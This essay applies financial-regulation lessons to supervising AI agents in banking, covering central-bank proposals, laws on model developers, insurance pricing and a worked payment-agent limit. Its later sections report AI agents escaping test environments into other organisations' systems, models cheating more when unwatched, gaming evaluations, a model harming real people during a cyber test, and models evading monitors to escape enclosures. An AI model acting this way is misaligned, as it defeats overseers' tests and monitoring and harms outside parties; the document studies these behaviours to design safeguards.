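The Bank of England is studying tools for the wider market, though none is yet a rule. In the June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse, like the circuit breakers that share markets already have. A halt that applied only to AI agents would be new, and it would require a way to identify which orders came from agents.

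Stopping the agents could also make matters worse. Suppose a falling market has 100 orders to sell and 80 to buy. If agents placed 70 of the sell orders and 40 of the buy orders, halting them leaves 30 to sell and 40 to buy, and prices probably steady. If agents placed 40 of the sell orders and 60 of the buy orders, halting them leaves 60 to sell and only 20 to buy, and the fall speeds up. A supervisor would need to work out within seconds which situation it was in before halting the agents.

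Simulations might provide some of that knowledge in advance. In Project Logos, the Bank, the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements are studying herding by placing agents based on language models in a simulated market. Researchers could, for example, run the same market shock with a thousand agents built on one model, then with the thousand divided among five models. The central banks may also look at remedies, such as giving agents goals that take account of public policy as well as profit.

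This is closest to a trial. The large advantage of a simulation over a sandbox is that it can include enough agents to fill a whole market without putting any customer's money at risk, so it can show effects that appear only at scale. But the results apply to the models that researchers chose and the market they built. And Breeden mentioned evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

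Breeden's most immediate worry was cyber attacks carried out with AI, which could disrupt several banks at once. She asked whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, citing Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, as an example. Other possibilities for recovery were setting up a completely separate backup system for each important firm, or requiring firms to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly on empty machines.

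Like deposit insurance, these measures would limit the damage whatever caused the failure. But a neighbouring bank can't help if the same attack or the same faulty software has disabled it too. A separate backup would survive that, but only if it ran on different software, which makes it expensive to build and maintain. Anand and colleagues reported in October that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because both central banks feared serious disruption sooner than they had expected.

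### Hong Kong's discussion paper

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority took an approach similar to Britain's, but it asked for comments on governance designed for agents. On 2 November it launched Project SAGE, a study of how agents might be used in finance, supported by an expert group. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026) reported that the project will examine how a firm can confirm which agent it is dealing with and what that agent is allowed to do. The uses under study include shopping, companies' cash management and payments between machines.

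The authority also published a discussion paper on how banks should govern agents. Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response by graduate student Kerry Thornhill, says the discussion paper sets out preliminary views and creates no new obligations. The authority proposed that banks tell customers about agents, offer human help and review, keep meaningful human oversight, and be able to trace what an agent did.

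Thornhill's response uses an invented case to show what human review can and can't fix. A woman earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a regular contract, and applies for a loan that requires a monthly income of HK$30,000. The bank's agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts and refuses the loan. A reviewer can correct this by reading her bank statements. In a second version, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes contracts with less than 90 days' notice. A reviewer checking the agent's work would find no error, and the customer's complaint is about the rule. A bank that counts only agents' mistakes would miss this second kind of complaint, even if the rule is bad.

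EconoTimes noted that in October the authority had also raised a register of important AI agents as a topic for the paper, without announcing a requirement. A register could show how many banks depend on the same supplier, which no bank can see on its own. It would be useful soon, since agents featured in more than 60% of the projects in the second round of the authority's AI sandbox.

Hong Kong officials have been firm that banks are responsible for their use of AI, but the details remain open. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reported that the HKMA's head of enforcement would never accept a bank blaming the machine for a failure in its controls. Banks appear to like the HKMA's approach, although Lai (2026), in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI*, warned that smaller ones could struggle with model governance. The HKMA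 is also building a toolkit with the FCA, the Saudi central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to help banks and supervisors judge whether a use of AI is reliable. 香港中通社's *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (2026) gave early 2027 as the target for its release.

For now, Hong Kong is waiting while it runs a trial. It has published its thinking earlier than the US agencies, so banks can object before they build systems based on guesses about what it will require.

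### Rules for the companies that build the models

Bank supervisors can tell a bank to switch off an agent, but they have little authority over the company that built its underlying model. Other authorities are starting to fill that gap:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Closest response |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December | Waiting, with outside audits |
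| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Waiting, with incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Waiting, with incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Waiting, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Commission has had powers over models since 2 August | Limit |
| Amodei's power to block training | Proposal | Close to pre-approval |
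| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal | Limit, with time for a trial |

Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. The accord counts as a form of waiting because no launch depends on the result of an audit. Auditors could still make the wait more informative if they publish what they find.

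The three state laws also let developers launch first. California requires them to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered company's revenue, so publicity will probably deter violations more than the fine does. Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026.

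The European Commission has stronger powers. It can evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so these powers limit damage after a launch. In early December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts developers' own testing out of the Commission's reach, which would leave a gap if an agent causes harm before its release.

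Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants legislators to go further, though he opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant for the period when a mistake could spread furthest, because a model with an undetected fault might pass it on to its successor.

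Two or three months is a short time to wait for an accident. If a model would cause one serious incident a year on average, at random times, the chance of seeing none is 78% over 90 days and 85% over 60. The proposal therefore makes sense mainly if outside testers use the time to search for faults. They would need access to the model from the first day, and someone would need the power to extend the wait if the testers found a problem.

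*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is fair, because a large company can afford evaluators and audits more easily than a new competitor can. A revenue threshold like New York's would partly meet the objection by exempting small firms. But a company can gain from a rule that also makes its products safer, so we can't tell from the charge whether a wait would reveal faults. The delay would also burden the leading developers, who would have to keep their best model out of their own research for up to three months.

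### The first reported incidents

Developers have begun to disclose cases in which their agents acted outside their instructions, including some in which agents escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Anand and colleagues mention one such case, involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. They also describe a hack of South Korean banks in which, according to CrowdStrike, a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. Any loss history should record these two cases separately, because in the first the agents did something their developer had not intended, while in the second a person apparently used AI tools to commit a crime.

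These disclosures are the start of the record that supervisors lack, but nobody can yet calculate a failure rate from them, because that also requires a count of the tasks that went normally. Ten incidents in ten thousand tasks would be alarming, while ten in ten billion might not be. The number of reports also depends on how closely each developer monitors its agents. A careful company will find more incidents than a careless one, and may look more dangerous as a result.

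## Which lessons carry over to AI agents?

Using finance as a guide to AI agents means judging something new by a familiar case, as US supervisors did when they compared credit default swaps to letters of credit. That comparison held for some features and failed for others, so it is safer to compare finance and AI agents one feature at a time.

### How much damage could an agent do?

Financial supervisors usually start with the size of a position. A bank that lends $100 can lose $100, and even a swap contract specifies an amount. An AI agent has no contract size. The damage it could do depends on what actions its tools and passwords allow and how many customers and systems it can affect. If an agent only makes payments, a spending limit is a good substitute for contract size. If it can delete records or change who has access to a system, there is no obvious substitute.

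Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, avoid the need for a figure by sorting actions into 12 classes, mostly by how hard they are to undo. (Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC.) The classes run from reading data, through drafting text and moving funds, to changing access rights and creating other agents. A bank would write a profile for each agent that lists permitted and forbidden actions, and claims that the agent performs the permitted ones reliably in a stated business, at a stated level of autonomy and under stated controls. In one example, an agent that investigates failed payments may read data and write internal notes, but may not move money or contact anyone outside the bank.

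The treatment of human approval is particularly good. A bank can't claim that people control an agent just because its settings require their approval. The logs must also show that reviewers take their time and sometimes refuse. The bank can check this by inserting proposals it knows are wrong and blocking them before they take effect. If a model update could change the agent's behaviour, the profile is no longer valid until the bank retests the agent.

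The profiles have three levels of assurance, and at the lower two all the evidence comes from the bank. The scheme is still a working draft, so nobody has shown that two banks would describe the same agent in the same words. Because each profile covers one agent at one bank, the agents in a hundred good profiles could all depend on the same model without any of the banks noticing. A supervisor who collected the profiles could find this shared dependence.

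Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a single score for the systems that AI companies use internally, modelled on the risk-weighted assets in Basel III, the international capital rules written after the financial crisis:

exposure = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.1 scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5. If the company connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.6, the score becomes 30 and the company must add safeguards. This is sensible because the danger can grow a great deal without any change to the model.

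Scoring each system's reach relative to the widest is a flaw, however. If every system's reach grows tenfold, no score changes, even though the possible damage has grown. Mehta wants to detect risk building up across the whole industry, and plain counts of users and permissions would do that better.

### Who absorbs the loss?

Bank capital works because money can fully compensate depositors for their losses. Money can also compensate someone for an agent's mistaken payment, but it can't undo a leak of medical records or the harm from disabling a hospital's computers. The lesson about holding funds to absorb losses therefore applies to agents whose mistakes are financial, and much less to agents that cause other kinds of harm.

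Mehta's "buffers" are precautions rather than funds. A company with a high exposure score would have to test more, isolate its systems, release them more slowly or accept outside audits. These measures may prevent a failure, but they don't compensate anyone harmed by one. The requirement also depends on two other scores. One counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access, so 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can't see inside the model count as only 200. The other measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

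Companies would have an incentive to game all three scores. Mehta borrows a remedy from the Basel Committee, which limits how far banks can lower their risk-weighted assets by using their own models. The total can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. For AI, the equivalent would be standard tables for rating autonomy and reach. But the analogy is weak where it matters most. A model's capability can't be checked the way an auditor checks a bank's balance sheet, whose two sides must be equal. And once a harmful system has spread, no institution can step in the way a central bank lends to a bank in trouble.

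Mehta acknowledges these gaps and the objection that the scores might give false assurance. That objection seems right for now, because nobody has calibrated the scores. The proposal's reporting system looks closer to ready. If the same attack works against systems at two companies, a central body that receives reports from both can warn other companies without calculating any score.

Insurance is a more direct source of funds. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing it from the record of what an agent did in each task, combined with what the customer had at stake. Deleting a file costs little in a test system and possibly a fortune in a bank's payment system. In simplified form:

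expected claim = chance of a loss × share caused by the agent × insured part of the loss

Suppose a task has a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, entirely through the agent's fault, and the customer bears the first $10,000. The expected claim is 0.001 × $40,000, or $40.

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of pricing insurance for AI agents on 25,000 simulated tasks. Charging every customer of a product the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per task, while pricing from activity records cut it to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000–20,000 per task, so they would tend to leave and the insurer would be left with high-risk ones. Activity records could also show when a person should check a task before the agent acts. On 1,000 real records from coding agents, checking 18.8% of tasks limited extreme losses as effectively as a more cautious method that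 checked 51.3%.

These results are weak evidence that the method would predict real claims. The losses came from rules that Xu and colleagues wrote, using much of the same information as the prices, so the small error shows only that the method is consistent. They based the size of losses on 31 public cases because insurers have no closed claims to share. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels, but they were checking whether the rules were reasonable, not whether the dollar amounts were right. On real coding records, the risk score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues present the results as a way to compare policies, not as final insurance rates.

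Their most useful conclusion, which probably doesn't depend on the dollar amounts, is that an insurer can price coverage for an agent only in a defined role, with fixed tasks and limited permissions. The more kinds of things an agent can do, the more comparable records the insurer needs, and an unrestricted agent has no limit on what it can do. An insurer could learn to price coverage for an agent that pays approved suppliers, but not for a general assistant that might do anything its owner can do.

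Insurance also has trouble with faults that all copies share. If q is the chance of a shared failure in a year, then for an insurer with very many customers:

variance of the average claim → q(1 − q) × (shared loss − ordinary loss)²

The result does not depend on the number of customers. Suppose q, the chance of a shared failure in a given year, is 5%, and the average customer claims $100 in an ordinary year and $10,000 in a year with a shared failure. The insurer has to collect about $595 a year from each customer to break even, but in a bad year it owes each of them $10,000. Xu and colleagues therefore want a separate layer of coverage for failures caused by a common model update, with limits, reinsurance or government support. Without it, an insurer of agents could be unable to pay what it owes, as AIG was.

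### Warning signs and shared failure

No market sets a daily price on the chance that an AI agent will fail. This may matter less than it seems for dangers that build slowly, since market prices gave little warning of the financial crisis. It matters more for sudden failures, because a customer may not notice a mistaken payment until the next statement. Supervisors of agents need other warning signs, such as counts of blocked actions, staff corrections and complaints.

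The lesson about shared failure carries over best. Banks that run their agents on the same AI model are in a similar position to the dealers and rating agencies that relied on versions of the Gaussian copula. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that the danger to the whole system depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how similar they are, how much infrastructure they share and how much supervisors can see. Gong has not tested the full model behind this argument, but the history of securitisation supports the point about similarity.

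A fault can spread faster through AI models than it did through rating models. A flawed rating model did its damage over several years, as banks created new securities. A flawed update to an AI model can reach every agent that uses the model within a day. The supplier can withdraw the update just as quickly, whereas nobody could recall a mortgage security.

### Speed, reversibility and reach

Knight Capital's faulty program did its damage in 45 minutes. Xu and colleagues cite a case in which an AI agent destroyed a company's working database in nine seconds. The lesson that limits must act automatically therefore applies to AI agents too, probably even more strongly than to share trading.

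The comparison is more mixed for reversibility. Exchanges could cancel absurd trades in 2010 because both sides were subject to their rules, but a bank often can't recall a transfer once the recipient has withdrawn the money. On the other hand, a bank can switch an agent off today, while a firm that has sold ten years of default protection can't walk away. Switching an agent off becomes harder once the bank no longer employs the people who used to do the work, so it is best to build in an exit near the start.

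Finance's largest advantage over AI oversight was its supervisors' reach, at least in share trading, where brokers and exchanges could block any order. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation controls, agents from several organisations working under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. A bank can stop its own agents, but it can't stop a chain of failures that runs through its customers' and suppliers' agents. The law can have similar gaps. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and relies on occasional checks that are poorly suited to systems that act all the time. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 or August 2028, and many agents will not count as high-risk.

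In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton suggests using payments to regain some of this reach. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England and wrote this on its staff blog, which does not speak for the Bank. Banks, card networks and payment companies already block transactions under sanctions and money-laundering laws. They could also register accounts that agents control, limit what the agents buy and how much they spend through those accounts, flag unusual activity, and cut an agent off in an emergency. Authorities can relax the limits if the fears prove exaggerated.

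This is a good proposal for harms that involve money. In one of Denton's examples, an agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user. A simple spending cap would have stopped it. But payment controls would not have stopped the agent that destroyed a database, because it did not need to pay anyone. An agent using its owner's ordinary card may also look just like the owner, so registration would miss the people most determined to avoid it. Denton recognises that agents could use crypto instead, but notes that they would usually need an exchange or a stablecoin issuer to turn tokens into ordinary money. That leaves authorities some control for as long as most sellers want ordinary money.

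### When a model can recognise a test

Trials and pre-approval are less reliable for AI agents than for financial products. Both assume that a product will work after launch as it did before, but some AI models behave differently when there are signs of a test. Banks have sometimes made their accounts look better for inspection, as when Lehman Brothers moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter in 2008. But this did not change the products themselves, since a borrower's chance of repaying a loan does not depend on whether an examiner is reading the file.

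The closest parallel to such models is the software that reduced some diesel cars' emissions only during official tests, a comparison made in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026). Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but training can produce similar behaviour in a model without anyone intending it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published some of the best evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage. When reasoning in writing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The researchers warned that a clean result could not rule out sabotage, because a model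 might sabotage work only when it was confident of not being caught.

The same study also suggests that tests of routine work can be made fairly realistic. The researchers took ordinary coding tasks from AISI's own records, re-created them in a simulation, and asked the models which version was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The models found the sabotage tests easier to spot, probably in part because opportunities for sabotage are rare in real work. So a bank that copies real tasks closely may be able to measure how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, but still not know what the agent would do with an unusual opportunity to break the rules.

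Those models are now about a year old, and newer ones seem to recognise tests more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A supervisor would need that estimate to correct the test results.

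A small experiment suggests that the change can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, and the model did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version (57% and 53%). The results, which peralice calls very tentative, come from a single task.

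A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Unusual data transfers alerted AISI's security team, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The trial therefore caused harm outside the test, which financial sandboxes guard against by limiting the number of customers.

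*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that re-created the incident. In its written reasoning, the model often treated the people it was attacking as part of the test, on grounds that did not hold up. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appeared to think that nothing was real. This is the right default for a supervisor, since a customer still loses money if an agent makes a real payment in the mistaken belief that it is simulated.

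Making tests more realistic helps, but AISI found that an agent could use its surroundings and what it knew of the institute's work to figure out where it was. Removing the details may not solve this, because an empty environment is also a clue. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends stating whether each safety claim still holds when a model recognises the test. An approver could then accept a claim that an agent can't spend more than £500, if software outside the model enforces the limit, but give much less weight to a claim that the agent would never try to spend more.

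Checks after launch avoid part of this problem, but they are weakening too, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute told models to break out of simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that in the weakest enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. Even so, the result is a reason to prefer limits that work whether or not anyone notices the agent misbehaving.

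### A payment agent with 10,000 clean tests

Suppose a bank wants an agent to pay customers' bills, and in testing the agent completes 10,000 tasks without paying the wrong amount or the wrong person. The failure rate could still be 0.03% per task, by the calculation used for loans that have never defaulted. At that rate, an agent doing a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times. If the average bill is $200 and the bank recovers nothing, these failures would cost $60,000 a day, or six cents per task. The bank could build that into its prices, as it does with defaults on car loans.

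The bound holds only if the agent behaves in tests as it does in real use. If it recognised half the tests and was careful only in those, only the other 5,000 would count as evidence, and the bound would be 0.06%. If it recognised 99% of them, the bound would be almost 3%, or nearly 30,000 failures a day.

A fault that a model update gives to every copy is more dangerous. Suppose the bank has installed 12 updates without one. Each update counts as one observation, however many bills the agents paid in between, so the chance of a shared failure could still be 22% per update. To bring the bound down to 1%, the bank would need 299 clean updates, which would take about 25 years at one a month. It can't wait for that evidence, so the limit on size has to work without it:

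payments per hour × largest payment × hours needed to stop ≤ money set aside

If the bank sets aside $1 million, caps each payment at $500 and needs an hour to stop the agent, it can allow 2,000 payments an hour, or 48,000 a day. If it can stop the agent in 15 minutes, it can allow 8,000 an hour. The payment system has to enforce the cap, because a faulty agent might ignore its own. A reasonable set of rules would be:

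| Rule | Setting | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Size cap | 2,000 payments an hour, at most $500 each | The $1 million, the $500 and the assumed hour |
| Updates | A new model handles 5% of payments for its first week | Both figures |
| Data | Monthly counts of tasks, failures, near misses and blocked actions for each model version, plus outside checks on 500 random payments a day | The sample size and what counts as a near miss |
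| Stop | Six known failures in an hour, or one attempt to get around a limit | Both triggers |
| Expansion | Double the cap after three months if at most seven checked payments were wrong, and the bank has doubled the fund or halved the stopping time | The three months, the doubling and the 95% confidence level |

The stop rule rarely triggers by accident. At 2,000 payments an hour and a failure rate of 0.03%, the bank should expect 0.6 failures an hour. Six or more in an hour would occur by chance about once in three years, whereas a shared fault would cause six within seconds. The rule works only if the bank knows about the failures, so it also needs fast signals, such as a jump in payments to new recipients. Stopping after a single attempt to get around a limit is stricter and will sometimes interrupt a harmless agent. That seems worth accepting, because such an attempt suggests that the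 tests missed something.

After a stop, the bank should set conditions for restarting rather than a date. AISI did this after its own incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. It resumed most of its testing about two months later.

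The checks on random payments are better evidence than the original tests, because the agent can't tell which real payments someone will check later. Three months of checks cover 45,000 payments. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.03% would have a 4% chance of passing with seven or fewer failures, while an agent with a rate of 0.01% would have a 91% chance. But even a perfect result provides little evidence about the next update, so the bank also has to increase the fund or stop the agent faster before it raises the cap.

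A supervisor also has to add up the possible losses across banks. If 50 banks follow these rules with agents built on the same model, a single bad update could cost them a combined $50 million in an hour. The supervisor therefore needs to know which model each agent uses, and may want to cap the total possible loss for each model.

### Were the financial cases chosen because they failed?

Credit default swaps, subprime securities and the crash of 2010 are famous for the harm they did. People who choose cases from memory will mostly choose disasters, and may then conclude that new products are usually dangerous and that waiting to regulate them usually fails. Suppose 200 new financial products appeared and six did serious harm, a rate of 3%. In a history covering only those six and four successes, the rate would be 60%.

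Part of this objection has no good answer. There is no agreed list of financial innovations to count from, so we can't tell from the history how often new products cause serious losses. The history probably also makes waiting look worse than it is, because few people write about the times a supervisor waited and nothing happened. Pre-approval may look better than it is, since there is no record of the good that useful products would have done if an authority hadn't refused them.

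The objection is weaker against comparisons in which the same event hit people under different rules. For example, fame explains why people remember the failure of FTX, but not why customers in Japan did so much better than those of the international exchange. The objection is also weaker against Haldane and Madouros's comparison of about a hundred banks, because their sample included banks that survived. Neither answer fully meets the objection, since people can also pick comparisons for their neat results.

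A fairer test would choose the cases before looking at their outcomes. Researchers could, for example, count how many of the futures contracts that US exchanges have self-certified since 2000 caused serious harm. The rate would probably be very low, because many new contracts attract little trading and disappear. But most of those contracts resemble older ones far more closely than AI agents resemble anything before them, so even an accurate rate would be a doubtful guide to how often AI agents will cause serious harm.

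The objection affects how much caution is justified, but not the calculation of the payment agent's cap, which doesn't use a failure rate from finance. If serious failures of new products are as rare as 3%, waiting three months between expansions may harm customers more through delay than it helps them by preventing losses. A bank with a fast, well-rehearsed way to stop the agent could then reasonably expand sooner.
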